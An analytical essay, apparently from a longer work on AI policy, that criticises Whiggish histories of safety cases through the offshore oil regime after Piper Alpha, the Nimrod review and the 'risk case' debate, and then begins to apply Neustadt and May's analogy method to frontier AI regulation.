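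Jardine makes the same point more concretely. A historian describing any change has to define the earlier state partly by what did not yet exist. A history of how offshore safety cases began, for example, has to mention that platforms once had none. In his American Historical Association essay, Cronon adds that the public reasonably wants to know how the present came about, and he gives Whig history "two cheers" for trying to tell them. He asks only that historians avoid judging people by standards that would seem unfair if someone in the future applied them to us.

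These replies dispose of the idea that selection or hindsight is wrong in itself. They do not excuse all four faults equally.

A history of safety cases may end in the present, but it cannot use their existence today to explain why a government adopted them in 1992. Jardine, who defends a good deal of presentism, still rejects stories built as "fated convergences onto present beliefs". Hull (1979), an earlier defender, writes that tracing how ideas develop requires actual connections between them rather than "logical" ones. By that test, the resemblance between offshore safety cases and earlier nuclear ones does not show that one led to the other. A historian would need to find somebody who read about nuclear licensing and proposed it for oil.

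Studying only the adopters of safety cases is a more serious fault when the history is used as a precedent than in ordinary history. An account of how safety cases developed can reasonably focus on those who adopted them, but judging whether safety cases are worth copying also requires looking at those who did not.

Anachronism is only sometimes a fault. Jardine argues persuasively that historians need some of it, and Chang that the categories people used about themselves do not always best explain what they did. A modern label does harm when a reader draws a conclusion from it that the facts would not support under the old label. Wilkinson's relabelling of the 1984 safety reports, for example, does harm only if someone counts the reports as an early success for safety cases.

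Any hundred-word history must leave out most of the conflict and chance events. This is a fault only if a missing dispute or chance event would have changed the lesson.

### Questions for the origin paragraph

With those limits, the four faults become questions that a reader can put to any short history of safety cases:

- If the story stopped at an earlier date, would the writer still describe the older methods in the same way?
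- Who wanted something else, and does the writer give their reasons?
- Does any conclusion depend on a term that people at the time did not use, or used differently?
- Who brought the change about, who resisted it, and what could easily have gone another way?

Buhl and colleagues' paragraph is less Whiggish than the three-step summary of it suggests. It has no heroes or villains, and it presents the views of the method's critics, which the Whig historians Butterfield described rarely did for the other side.

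Buhl and colleagues' only comment on how the older rules performed is that they "did not encourage developers to comprehensively assess the safety of their systems". This describes the rules by what they lacked compared with their successor. An inspector in 1975 could have described the same rules as clear, quick to check and easy to enforce in court, and Wilkinson's example of the power press regulations suggests that such an inspector would sometimes have had a point. The end of the history is just as convenient, because the list of adopters finishes with "more recently AI-related industries", which brings it to the paper's own subject.

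Buhl and colleagues focus on the winners. They name only industries that adopted safety cases, and the critics they cite all comment on the finished method. They mention nobody who had wanted stricter rules, better-funded inspectors or stronger unions instead.

Most of their modern vocabulary is harmless, but "developers" is an exception. In AI, the developer is the company that trains a model, and it often runs the model too. Offshore, the law put the duty on the platform's operator, and the people most at risk were the workers who lived on the platform. They could see leaks and broken equipment, and might have refused to keep working if they had felt able to. A reader who pictures developers assessing a product will not think to ask about the workforce.

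The paragraph is weakest on conflict and chance. The old approach "was questioned", and safety cases "emerged" and then "spread", with no mention of who was responsible and no cause given except accidents. A reader needs an account by someone with different sympathies to learn who questioned the old approach and what else they wanted.

### A rival account of the offshore regime

Even detailed histories of Britain's offshore regime tend to run from disaster to disaster. *Lessons from the North Sea*, which considers the British system as a model for the United States, begins its history with the 1965 collapse of the Sea Gem platform, which killed 13 workers, and culminates in Piper Alpha. Britain built a major oil industry in the 23 years between the two disasters.

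Woolfson, Foster and Beck describe those years as a struggle between the oil companies, their workers and the British state. Whyte (1999) summarises their book, *Paying for the Piper* (1996), in a doctoral thesis on the same industry, *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*. They argue that British governments let American multinationals extract oil as fast as they liked, and that the companies imported a management style hostile to unions. A foreman could send a man ashore on the next helicopter because he disliked the man's long hair. Workers therefore had little chance to press for safer conditions. After Piper Alpha they organised a series of unofficial disputes over safety, and the operators responded to the reforms with what Woolfson, Foster and Beck call a "strategy of containment".

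Whyte sets the book in a tradition that began with W. G. Carson's *The Other Price of Britain's Oil* (1982). Carson calculated that offshore workers were about eleven times as likely to die in an accident at work as construction workers, and nearly nine times as likely as miners. He found from the fatal accident reports that most of the accidents had the same ordinary causes as industrial accidents on land, although people commonly put the high death rate down to the North Sea and to work at the frontier of technology.

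Carson blamed legal gaps, a lack of resources and a general reluctance to enforce the law, at a time when Britain needed oil quickly to rescue its balance of payments. The Department of Energy was responsible for both offshore safety and encouraging fast extraction. Carson recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, and giving offshore workers the safety representatives that workers on land already had. Governments did neither for six years. Within three months of Piper Alpha, the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, provided for safety representatives, and Lord Cullen later recommended the change of regulator.

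Buhl and colleagues suggest that the old regime failed because it relied on fixed rules. Judging by Carson's evidence, it seems to have failed because the officials who should have enforced the law had too few resources and too much interest in the oil. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies. Safety cases are a plausible cure if the problem was fixed rules, but if it was enforcement, the cure is a well-staffed regulator with no stake in production, and without one safety cases could fail in the same way. Anyone drawing a lesson for frontier AI from the enforcement explanation would worry about who reviews the safety case before worrying about its format.

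Even a sharp fall in deaths after 1993 would not show how much safety cases had contributed, because the reforms changed several things at once. Barrell (1992) describes a single regulatory body for offshore safety as a principal recommendation of the Cullen report, and says that the government immediately accepted the whole report. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says the safety case regulations implemented only some of the principal recommendations.

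The thinking behind self-regulation also had opponents long before Piper Alpha. Whyte recounts how the Robens Committee, whose 1972 report shaped British workplace safety law, held that apathy was the greatest obstacle to safety at work. It wanted less law and more responsibility for managers. Nichols and Armstrong summed up its reasoning as "too much law encourages apathy" and tested its assumptions in a factory with a progressive management and the motto "Safety before Production". All five accidents they examined there happened while workers were trying to keep production going or restore it. Their study is evidence that informed people objected at the time, although five accidents in one factory cannot refute a national policy. A history in which accidents discredited rules and a better method emerged leaves that objection out.

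### Where the oil companies stood

The sources disagree about whether the industry wanted safety cases. Five years after the disaster, an article in The Independent described Cullen as dragging "a reluctant industry by the scruff of its neck" into modern safety management. Warnings about costs give that description some support. Whyte (1995) quotes a prediction that a 3% increase in costs would cut the number of economically viable fields by 10%, and reports a City firm's estimate that the total effect might add 10–15% to the cost of offshore operations.

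Beck and Woolfson, however, write in *The Hidden Deregulation of Britain's Offshore Oil Industry* that the operators co-operated with the authorities in designing the new regime. *Hazards*, a campaigning magazine on workplace safety, goes further, reporting that the oil lobby strongly supported safety cases as a form of monitored self-regulation, first in Britain after Piper Alpha and later in the United States.

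These accounts are compatible if the companies disliked the cost of reform but preferred safety cases to detailed rules imposed from outside. They may have had good reasons, since operators know their own platforms. Still, this preference would help explain why safety cases spread, whether or not they save lives. Beck and Woolfson, who are critics of the regime, put the industry's spending on safety improvements since 1990 at about £2.6 billion. This doesn't show that platforms became safer, but it counts against dismissing the regime as paperwork, since companies do not usually spend that much on a formality.

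### Testing the rival account

The four questions also apply to critics of the regime. Whyte quotes Woolfson and colleagues calling Piper Alpha "an inevitable outcome" of the way industrial relations had developed offshore. This is the destination fault again, except that the history leads to a disaster instead of an achievement. Other researchers whom Whyte cites found that managers on the platform had systematically ignored workers' repeated warnings about unsafe practices and suspected leaks. Poor industrial relations may have made a catastrophe more likely, but many platforms with similar management did not explode.

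Whyte treats Carson as a forerunner, much as a Whig historian might treat Luther, and takes the later reforms as "solid testimony" to the force of Carson's analysis. Carson's recommendations anticipated the reforms, but this alone does not show that his book influenced anyone in government, and Whyte himself describes Parkinson's concession as a knee-jerk reaction to criticism.

Whyte writes openly as a Marxist who sides with the workforce, but that is no reason to ignore him. According to Jardine, Butterfield himself urged historians to learn from Marxist history and thought that partisanship can prompt people to question orthodoxies. Whyte and the writers he draws on found the strikes, the sackings and the reluctance to enforce the regulations, which is more than a neutral summary of those regulations would have revealed.

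Woolfson and colleagues' verdict on the new regime should be treated with more caution. They conclude that offshore safety had "as yet" improved little or not at all. They were careful with the figures, combining deaths with serious injuries and leaving out minor injuries, which companies report less reliably. But their book appeared three years after most of the regulations took effect, and operators had until 1995 to get their safety cases accepted. The industry also launched a cost-cutting programme in 1993, the Cost Reduction Initiative for the New Era. If conditions were poor in those years, spending cuts may have been to blame, and safety cases may have prevented something worse. Critics could fairly answer that a regime offers little protection if it cannot withstand a round of cost-cutting.

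Single incidents are also hard to interpret. In *Times Higher Education*, Woolfson reported that a government inspection of the Piper Bravo platform had found serious maintenance shortfalls and that, according to some sources, 11 important safety valves had failed to work properly during a shutdown. This shows that a safety case regime does not guarantee working valves, but also that an inspector found the problem before it killed anyone.

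Woolfson and colleagues therefore supply what the origin paragraph leaves out, but their account should not simply replace it. They have much stronger evidence that workers, companies and officials fought over the regime than that the regime failed.

### The paragraph rewritten

An author with about the same amount of space could write:

British regulators require safety cases in several hazardous industries, usually alongside prescriptive rules. The government introduced them offshore in 1992, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people and a public inquiry recommended them. The same reforms took responsibility for safety away from the department that promoted oil production, so it is hard to isolate the effect of safety cases. Critics have blamed the old regime's fixed rules, its weak enforcement, or both. Oil companies helped design the new regime, and researchers sympathetic to the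 workforce concluded in 1996 that safety had barely improved. Railways and the armed forces also use safety cases, but civil aviation mostly does not require them. Safety cases have spread because of political decisions after accidents as well as judgements about their merits.

This version shows people disagreeing, includes a sector that mostly went without safety cases, and does not describe the old rules solely by their defects. It also drops the unsourced claim that people saw safety cases as more comprehensive and flexible. Buhl and colleagues could still argue that safety cases *are* more flexible, but they would do better to make that claim as their own, in the part of the paper where they give reasons.

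The rewritten history has drawbacks. It is almost entirely about one industry in one country, because the evidence about who wanted what is best there, and it omits the petrochemical industry. An author who knew more about chemical plants might choose differently without being any more Whig. The rewritten history is also a less persuasive introduction to a paper recommending safety cases. Authors with a page limit may feel they have no room to begin with a dispute about North Sea oil. They could keep only the first sentence of the history, which is about where safety cases are in use and implies nothing about progress.

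### Bad history can accompany good policy

Butterfield came to see some value in the stories he had attacked. During the Second World War he published *The Englishman and His History* (1944), in which, as Jardine describes it, he praised the Whig interpretation for its influence on English statesmen, whose belief in a long national tradition of liberty encouraged moderation and compromise. He still thought the interpretation had contributed nothing to historical understanding. E. H. Carr accused him of changing his mind, but one can consistently hold that a story is bad history and that people acted well because they believed it.

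Even if Buhl and colleagues' paragraph had all four faults in their worst form, and portrayed the past as heroic regulators' progress towards the present, safety cases might still be the best available way to regulate frontier AI. A reader would have to stop counting the paragraph as evidence for safety cases, but would have no new evidence against them. Likewise, a scrupulous history that was fair to every party could introduce a bad proposal.

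The four questions are also more useful for finding gaps than for filling them. Here they pointed to a dispute over whether the old offshore regime failed because of its rules or its enforcement. Even a careful reading of a modern summary cannot settle that dispute, because the answer depends partly on the evidence Cullen heard and on his stated reasons for recommending both a new regulator and a new kind of document.

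## Reading the inquiry reports and regulations behind the story

Lord Cullen's 1990 report explains at length why he wanted both a new regulator and a new kind of document, the safety case, for the North Sea. The regulator's web page, HSE's *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster*, links to both volumes. A summary is enough to support the claim that Cullen recommended safety cases, but anyone who wants to call them *the* lesson of Piper Alpha needs the report itself, because that claim depends on what else he recommended and what he thought had gone wrong.

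The reader should keep an inquiry's findings about what happened, on which it has usually heard witnesses, apart from its recommendations about what to do next, which rest partly on prediction. It also helps to note which alternatives the inquiry rejected and why. The reader then needs the government's formal response, because ministers often accept a recommendation "in principle" and then change it. The reader also needs the law now in force, because nobody corrects old papers when ministers replace a regulation.

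Original records also settle small disagreements. Loss Prevention Bulletin, a journal about industrial accidents, dates Cullen's report to 13 November 1990. But according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, the energy secretary told the House of Commons on 12 November that he was publishing it that day. This date matters little, but the same kind of check can overturn more important claims.

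### What Cullen found wrong

Cullen had little physical evidence, and none of the platform's senior managers had survived. His inquiry sat for 180 days and heard most of the survivors. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin, witnesses and experts proposed many possible causes, and few could be conclusively ruled out. His account of the first explosion is therefore a careful inference.

He concluded that the most likely cause was a leak of condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump's pipework for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover. That night the other pump failed, and the night shift tried to start the first one without knowing that its valve was missing. The platform had a permit-to-work system, in which staff use signed forms to tell each other which equipment is out of service, but workers often departed from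 the procedure, and the people who needed to know about the missing valve did not find out.

Cullen blamed the platform's operator, Occidental, for being too easily satisfied that the permit system worked and for preparing poorly for a major emergency. He also blamed the government. Department of Energy inspectors had visited in June 1987 and again in June 1988, shortly before the disaster, and had missed faults that he thought they could readily have found. He thought there were too few inspectors and that their superiors had trained and guided them badly. He also criticised the regulations, many of which imposed particular solutions instead of setting objectives, had fallen behind the technology, and could lead a company to put compliance ahead of safety.

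Cullen thought the old regime failed because both its rules and its enforcement were poor, and he proposed a remedy for each. A writer who blames only fixed rules, or only weak inspectors, can quote him accurately but gives only half of his diagnosis.

### What he recommended, and where he got the idea

The first recommendation covers safety management as well as hazards. In the passages that Thompson and Taylor quote, Cullen wanted the operator to show that it had identified and provided controls for the major hazards, and that its safety management system was adequate. That system would include the company's objectives, how it would achieve them, the standards it had to meet, and how it would check that staff kept to those standards. The operator would audit the system regularly. The regulator would review a selection of those audits, conduct its own when it saw fit, and inspect the platform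 to confirm that the system produced results.

These checks address the permit-to-work failure more directly than the safety case does. Occidental already had a written procedure that looked adequate, but people did not follow it and nobody with authority noticed. A safety case describing that procedure could have looked adequate too. Someone who uses only the first sentence of Cullen's first recommendation as a precedent for AI includes the safety case but omits the auditors and inspectors who were supposed to test it.

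Most of the other recommendations are about equipment and daily work, including shift handovers, emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, protection against fire and blast, lifeboats, rescue vessels and training for the people who take command in an emergency. Many of the victims had died from smoke while sheltering in the accommodation block, and Cullen wanted every platform to have a refuge that would stay safe long enough to organise an escape. He also wanted employers to pay for training workers' safety representatives, and the law to protect those representatives from retaliation.

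Cullen modelled the offshore safety case mainly on the regime for chemical plants and similar sites on land. Officials were already often calling the safety reports under the 1984 regulations safety cases, so Wilkinson's later use of that name for both the onshore and offshore documents is less anachronistic than it looks. Cullen also studied Norway, where the authorities already expected companies to evaluate the safety of new platform designs. These links meet Hull's demand for an actual connection between earlier and later ideas. Tracing the offshore safety case to nuclear licensing would require further evidence of a connection, perhaps through the chemical regulations.

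Cullen considered leaving the Department of Energy in charge and improving it, an option a government committee had favoured in 1980, but he preferred the Health and Safety Executive. He also considered how far goals should replace detailed rules, and expected some detailed rules to remain. But he could not compare the accident records of British platforms with and without compulsory safety cases, because no British platform had yet operated under the requirement.

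Present-day users of safety cases disagree about whom the documents are for, and Cullen's original text also helps with this question. Thompson and Taylor write that Cullen alluded to the operator having to "demonstrate this to the regulatory body", and argue that the world has moved on and the workforce should be able to use the document too. In Cullen's report, that phrase describes a secondary purpose, because he thought the safety case was primarily a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe. Thompson and Taylor object that the modern safety case has become a document for the regulator, and the full passage supports that objection better than their summary of the passage does.

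### What the government enacted

The government accepted all 106 recommendations, but no single law put them into effect. *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990) reported that operators hoped for a prompt change of regulator. HSE took over in 1991, and the safety case regulations followed in 1992. In 1995 and 1996, ministers added separate regulations on platform management, on fire, explosion and emergency response, on pipelines, and on the design of installations and wells. People who speak of the "safety case regime" that followed Piper Alpha usually mean all of these measures, although the name refers only to the 1992 regulations.

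The safety case regulations have since changed twice, in 2005 and 2015, growing from 17 regulations and 8 schedules to 41 regulations and 14 schedules by Thompson and Taylor's count. The 2015 version drops helicopter collisions from the definition of a major accident and adds loss of control over a well and major environmental damage. It also covers fires and leaks that could easily have killed someone but did not. These changes came largely from a European directive after Deepwater Horizon. Thompson and Taylor found no sign of a thorough review of whether the existing regulations reduced major accidents. They also question whether a safety case should include information about room temperature, windows and washbasins.

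Cullen had his own reservations about how safety cases developed. He chaired another inquiry after a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, by which time British railways had safety cases too. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) quotes Cullen as seeing "an existing tendency for safety cases to become bureaucratic". Cullen thought they needed only to list the methods used and where to find the details. An assistant chief inspector of railways told him that having outside consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

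Anyone who cites Cullen as an authority for safety cases should cite both of his inquiries. In 1990 he predicted what safety cases would do offshore, and ten years later he described what companies had done with them on the railways. The later account is closer to evidence about how safety cases work, although it comes from a different industry and from witnesses called because of a fatal crash.

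### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A military board of inquiry investigated first. The defence secretary then appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, to look into the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

Haddon-Cave concluded that leaking fuel had met a pipe at about 400°C in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach. The design flaw was decades old. The aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing much alarm, and it was still flying well past its planned retirement.

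The Nimrod had a safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had commissioned from BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's original manufacturers. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave's review as saying that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. He thought the work was undermined from the start by a general assumption that the aircraft must be "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. None of the crews or engineers at the aircraft's home base took part, and very few knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

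The most damaging finding is that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards that the safety case did list "open" and 30% "unclassified", as Haddon-Cave reports in the executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces. In his 2017 speech he mentions only the 40%, and says the fatal hazard was among them. He also dates the outsourcing of the safety case to 2004–05, although the review dates the work from April 2001 to March 2005. Such slips or simplifications are natural in a speech eight years later, but they are a reason to cite the review for the facts rather than its author's own summary.

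In chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave describes how financial pressure led to repeated reorganisations and distracted the Ministry of Defence from airworthiness. The part of the ministry that supported the aircraft had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. A writer who cites Nimrod only to show that safety cases can be badly written leaves out his explanation of why so many people let a bad one through.

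He also thought the faults were common across the armed forces. Consultants who might never have visited an aircraft wrote long documents to justify their invoices, giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They described old aircraft as designed, not as they were after decades of wear. Above all, they set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be.

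Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that the ministry bring them in-house, shorten them, give front-line crews and engineers a major role in writing them, and rename them "risk cases". In 2017 he said they were "invaluable" when used properly. His review gives little support for abolishing safety cases or for assuming that requiring them is enough.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's judgement in the review that XV230 "would not have been lost" if the people who prepared its safety case had shown proper skill and care. It infers that safety cases are crucial to safety, provided that people use them effectively. The judgement is plausible, since the hazard was already on the list, but it shows only that a careful search for hazards would probably have saved the aircraft. A good fire inspection or a study of the ageing fuel system might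 also have saved it. The ministry's actual safety case wrongly reassured people, so Nimrod is an example of a safety-case regime failing, and the success is only hypothetical. The proviso about effective use is also a problem if it means that every safety case that precedes a disaster counts as one that people did not use effectively, because then no disaster can count against the method.

### How the risk case changed its meaning

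The term "risk case" has since entered the debate about AI. Clymer and colleagues cite Haddon-Cave and recommend that regulators review risk cases alongside safety cases, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial.'" According to Feakins and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report has cited this recommendation directly. They object that risk cases "were initially designed to replace, not complement, safety cases", and that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have rejected them. Readers can check both sides against the original recommendations and the official response.

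Haddon-Cave sets out his recommendations in full in his speech. The first is that the ministry should retain the safety case concept, with conditions. The second is that safety cases "should be re-named 'Risk Cases'" to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also recommends that the regulator and the armed services write them, and that a risk case be defined as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Each type of aircraft would have one such document, so Feakins and colleagues are right that he never intended a second document to set against the first. However, "replace" is a little strong for a proposal to keep the concept, reform it and rename it.

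The official response is in an annex by the External Audit Panel of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), a regulator that the ministry created in response to the review. The annex, *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, prints each recommendation with the defence secretary's 2009 reply and an update from 2012. The ministry rejected four recommendations, including the new name, which it thought would confuse people and was not needed to achieve what Haddon-Cave intended. It also declined to rename its "Director General Change" the "Director General Stability".

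The ministry kept the term "safety case" but accepted most of the substance of Haddon-Cave's proposal, including the new definition for military aviation. It promised to follow his principles for writing safety cases and to involve front-line staff. It agreed in principle to bring the work in-house, although manufacturers would still provide the initial safety case for a new design. Officials even used his term in some replies, promising regulations on "platform risk cases". The regulator's later manual, the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the old name and has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod example.

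Feakins and colleagues describe risk cases as a method that the ministry "reviewed and rejected". This is mostly wrong, because although the ministry rejected the label, the British military adopted much of Haddon-Cave's approach under another name.

Clymer and colleagues report the original proposal fairly. They write that Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases "changed to 'risk cases'", then openly present their own adaptation with "we recommend". But they keep his term for a very different document without pointing out the difference. In his risk case, the people responsible for an aircraft explain how they control its risks, whereas in theirs, outside experts argue that an AI system is dangerous, and a regulator weighs this against the developer's argument that it is safe. A reader who meets the term in a later report could easily suppose that a British inquiry had recommended this adversarial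 process. A different name, such as "opposing case", would have avoided the problem.

The two proposals differ most over who should do the writing. Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases to be "home-grown", because outside consultants knew too little about the aircraft. Clymer and colleagues want outsiders to concentrate on sources of risk, because safety arguments often have gaps that the people evaluating them may not notice. The Nimrod's history supports both concerns. The company that wrote the aircraft's safety case left hazards open, and Haddon-Cave severely criticised the independent adviser, QinetiQ, for failing to do its job. Hiring an outside reviewer is evidently not enough. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by proposing that regulators fund competent teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Haddon-Cave's findings support their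 diagnosis, but their remedy needs separate justification.

### Whether regulators must approve safety cases

Legal claims need the same treatment, and they go out of date faster. Buhl and colleagues write that in nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemicals, and rail, companies cannot get a licence to build or run a facility until a regulator has approved their safety case. Sujan and colleagues make a weaker claim, that companies in such industries have to *submit* a safety case to the regulator. The difference matters for AI because a developer who only has to submit a safety case could be free to release a model while the regulator reads it.

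The claim fits offshore oil best. Under the 2015 regulations, an operator may not run an installation until the authority has accepted its safety case. Thompson and Taylor add that acceptance lasts for the life of the installation and that, once it is given, the regulator can comment only on material changes or departures from the safety case. However, acceptance does not lead to a licence in the usual sense, because companies get licences to find and extract oil through a separate system.

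Onshore, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 require a "safety report" from the sites that hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances. The authority examines the report and tells the operator its conclusions. The operator of a new site must wait for those conclusions before building, and the authority must prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient. These are strong powers, but the regulations do not make a licence conditional on formal approval of the report.

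Nuclear operators need a licence. Its standard conditions require them to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, and to produce an adequate one for any operation that may affect safety. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, examines a selection of this work and can require operators to get its permission before major steps, such as starting up a reactor. The operator assesses much of the rest internally. "Approve" is a fair summary of the regulator's role for a new plant, but the regulator does not sign every safety case on the site. Its guide for inspectors on assessing safety cases has one appendix on common problems and another on the shortcomings that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case.

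For rail, Buhl and colleagues support a claim about a present-day requirement with British regulations from 2000, which had lapsed 18 years before they wrote. Those regulations had replaced a set from 1994, and the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations replaced them in 2006. Companies on the main line now need a safety certificate or a safety authorisation, which the rail regulator grants after assessing their safety management systems. Part of the point therefore still holds, because a company must satisfy a regulator before it runs trains.

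The 2006 regulations put a European directive into effect, and the change had little to do with how well safety cases had worked. The management system that an operator must now describe overlaps a good deal with what it would once have put in its safety case. Engineers also still write safety cases for railway signalling equipment under a European technical standard, so the rail industry still uses them. The change matters more for the list of adopters, because a history in which safety cases spread from one industry to the next does not account for an industry whose operators had to write them for about twelve years and then no longer did.

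### Why inquiry reports need criticism too

Inquiry reports are much better sources than a sentence in a policy paper, but they are also written for a purpose, by people who know how the disaster turned out. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who know the outcome of events tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Haddon-Cave calls the loss of XV230 an "accident waiting to happen" and, after listing six earlier failures, writes that "the inevitable happened". But aircraft of that type had flown for decades with the same hot pipes. To show that a fire was inevitable, he would have to know how often fuel leaked near them and how often such a leak caught fire. Like a Whig history, his seven-step list presents events as leading inevitably to a known outcome, though the outcome is a crash rather than progress.

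Some of his findings are much less vulnerable to hindsight bias than others. For example, BAE Systems recorded the open hazards in the safety case before the accident. The safety case was meant to find and deal with such dangers, so a critic can see that the work was unfinished without knowing about the crash. A useful rule is to give more weight to what people wrote down or were told before a disaster than to an inquiry's view of what they ought to have realised.

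An inquiry also answers the questions its sponsors set. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces Haddon-Cave's terms of reference. The defence secretary asked him to examine the Nimrod's safety case, assess where responsibility lay, and assess the process for compiling safety cases in the light of best practice. Nobody asked him whether another method would serve the armed forces better. His advice to retain safety cases rests on close study of them, but not on a comparison with an alternative. The search for responsibility also favours causes that a particular person could have prevented over diffuse ones, although his chapter on budget cuts shows that he partly resisted this.

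Independence can also be partial. The London Review of Books essay notes that the Nimrod Review had no statutory powers, worked in ministry premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. The essay still says that the review's conclusions, and its readiness to name the people at fault, leave no doubt about its independence. That seems right about blame, but it is harder to tell whether the setting affected which remedies seemed realistic.

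The two inquiries are also not independent. Cullen assisted Haddon-Cave's team, and Haddon-Cave acknowledged a "huge debt" to him at the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference in 2013. This was not improper, and a reviewer who ignored Cullen would have been careless. But a writer who cites both men as separate endorsements of the safety case is partly counting the same opinion twice.

Governments also commission inquiries to restore confidence. The organisational scholar Andrew Brown made this argument about Cullen's report in a 2004 article, *Authoritative Sensemaking in a Public Inquiry Report*. He treated the report as a piece of writing whose author had to make one version of events convincing. In his view, such reports take the politics out of a disaster, protect the standing of public institutions and calm people's fears by suggesting that we can control disasters. On this reading, a recommendation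 for a new kind of safety document helps reassure the public as soon as a minister accepts it, because it suggests that someone has understood the problem.

Brown's argument is a reason to read Cullen more critically, but it doesn't show that Cullen was wrong. An account can be both reassuring and accurate, and his criticism of the Department of Energy doesn't look like an attempt to protect its reputation. The argument is most useful for explaining what an inquiry is likely to leave out. A judge who must recommend changes that a government can carry out has little reason to conclude that nobody knows what would have prevented the accident, or that the industry may be too dangerous to run at the pace the country wants.

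The same need for reassurance affects the documents that follow an inquiry. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Announces New Air Safety Authority* (2009) said that the new body would ensure safety standards "of the highest order at all times". Three years later, the MAA External Audit Panel marked many of Haddon-Cave's recommendations "completed", which in most cases meant that the ministry had issued a regulation or created a post. The panel acknowledged that it had not examined in detail whether safety cases had become shorter. It also found that the involvement of front-line staff was still developing and that the new regulator had never been fully staffed.

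Even complete implementation would not show that a remedy worked. Cullen recommended offshore safety cases before any British operator had to write one, so his report cannot contain evidence of their effect. That evidence has to come from the later accident record and from research on how safety cases change what engineers and managers do. Thirty years after Cullen reported, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* still raised the question of which research methods could supply it.

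## Listing how the old industries and AI are alike and unlike

Even if safety cases made oil platforms safer, they might not do the same for frontier AI. That depends on whether AI shares the features of offshore oil that made safety cases work there. People who make such comparisons in their heads tend to notice the most vivid resemblance. *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, sets out their method for making the comparisons on paper, meant for officials who have little time and know little history.

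### Neustadt and May's lists

The method starts with the decision-maker writing down what is known, unclear, and presumed about the present situation. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, this delays the question "What can we do fast?" long enough to ask what the problem is.

When someone mentions a precedent, the decision-maker writes two more lists, one of likenesses and one of differences between the past case and the present one. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, repeats May's advice that an analogy needs more discussion until each list has at least three entries. Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* presents the method with a further column for what each likeness or difference implies. A reader needs that column to tell which of them should change the decision.

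Listing likenesses and differences can limit what a precedent supports as well as rule it out. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought of the 1930s, when the League of Nations failed to stop Japan, Italy and Germany. Neustadt and May supported his decision to send troops, but they saw the League's failure as a failure to repel aggressors and restore the old borders. The analogy therefore supported driving the North Koreans back, but not invading the North, which Truman did next. China entered the war, and the fighting lasted for years.

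### The swine flu decision of 1976

One of Neustadt and May's main cases began at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, where a new strain of influenza appeared among recruits early in 1976. Blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). The virus resembled the one that scientists then believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a report commissioned by the next administration's health secretary, says that more than 40 million people received the vaccine and the disease never reappeared. Officials halted the vaccinations after two months, following reports that 500 people had developed a paralysing nerve disease and more than 30 of them had died (History News Network).

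In the chapter *Sencer Decides*, Neustadt and Fineberg reconstruct how the idea took hold. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), met his vaccine advisers on 10 March. None of them expected a literal repeat of 1918, because doctors now had antibiotics and the virus had been mild when last seen in the 1920s. But nobody could prove that it would be mild again, and they all still had 1918 in mind. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They told Neustadt and Fineberg these figures afterwards but did not mention them at the meeting, because they regarded them as personal judgement, not science.

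Sencer then wrote a nine-page memorandum that went to the president. It had separate headings for "Facts" and "Assumptions", much as Neustadt and May would later recommend. His second fact was that the virus was related to the one implicated in a pandemic that had killed 450,000 Americans. This was true, but it encouraged readers to expect a similar death toll. He also listed as a fact that severe epidemics recur about every ten years, although little was known about how pandemics had spread in any years except 1918, 1957 and 1968. Under assumptions he wrote of "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, which few people would take to mean 2%. CDC officials later complained that the health secretary and the White House made too much of 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg trace that emphasis to this memorandum.

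Using only what the experts knew in March, a stricter version of the first list would have looked something like this:

- Known: a new strain had passed from person to person at Fort Dix, and people under about 50 had no natural protection against it.
- Unclear: whether the virus was still spreading anywhere, and how dangerous it was.
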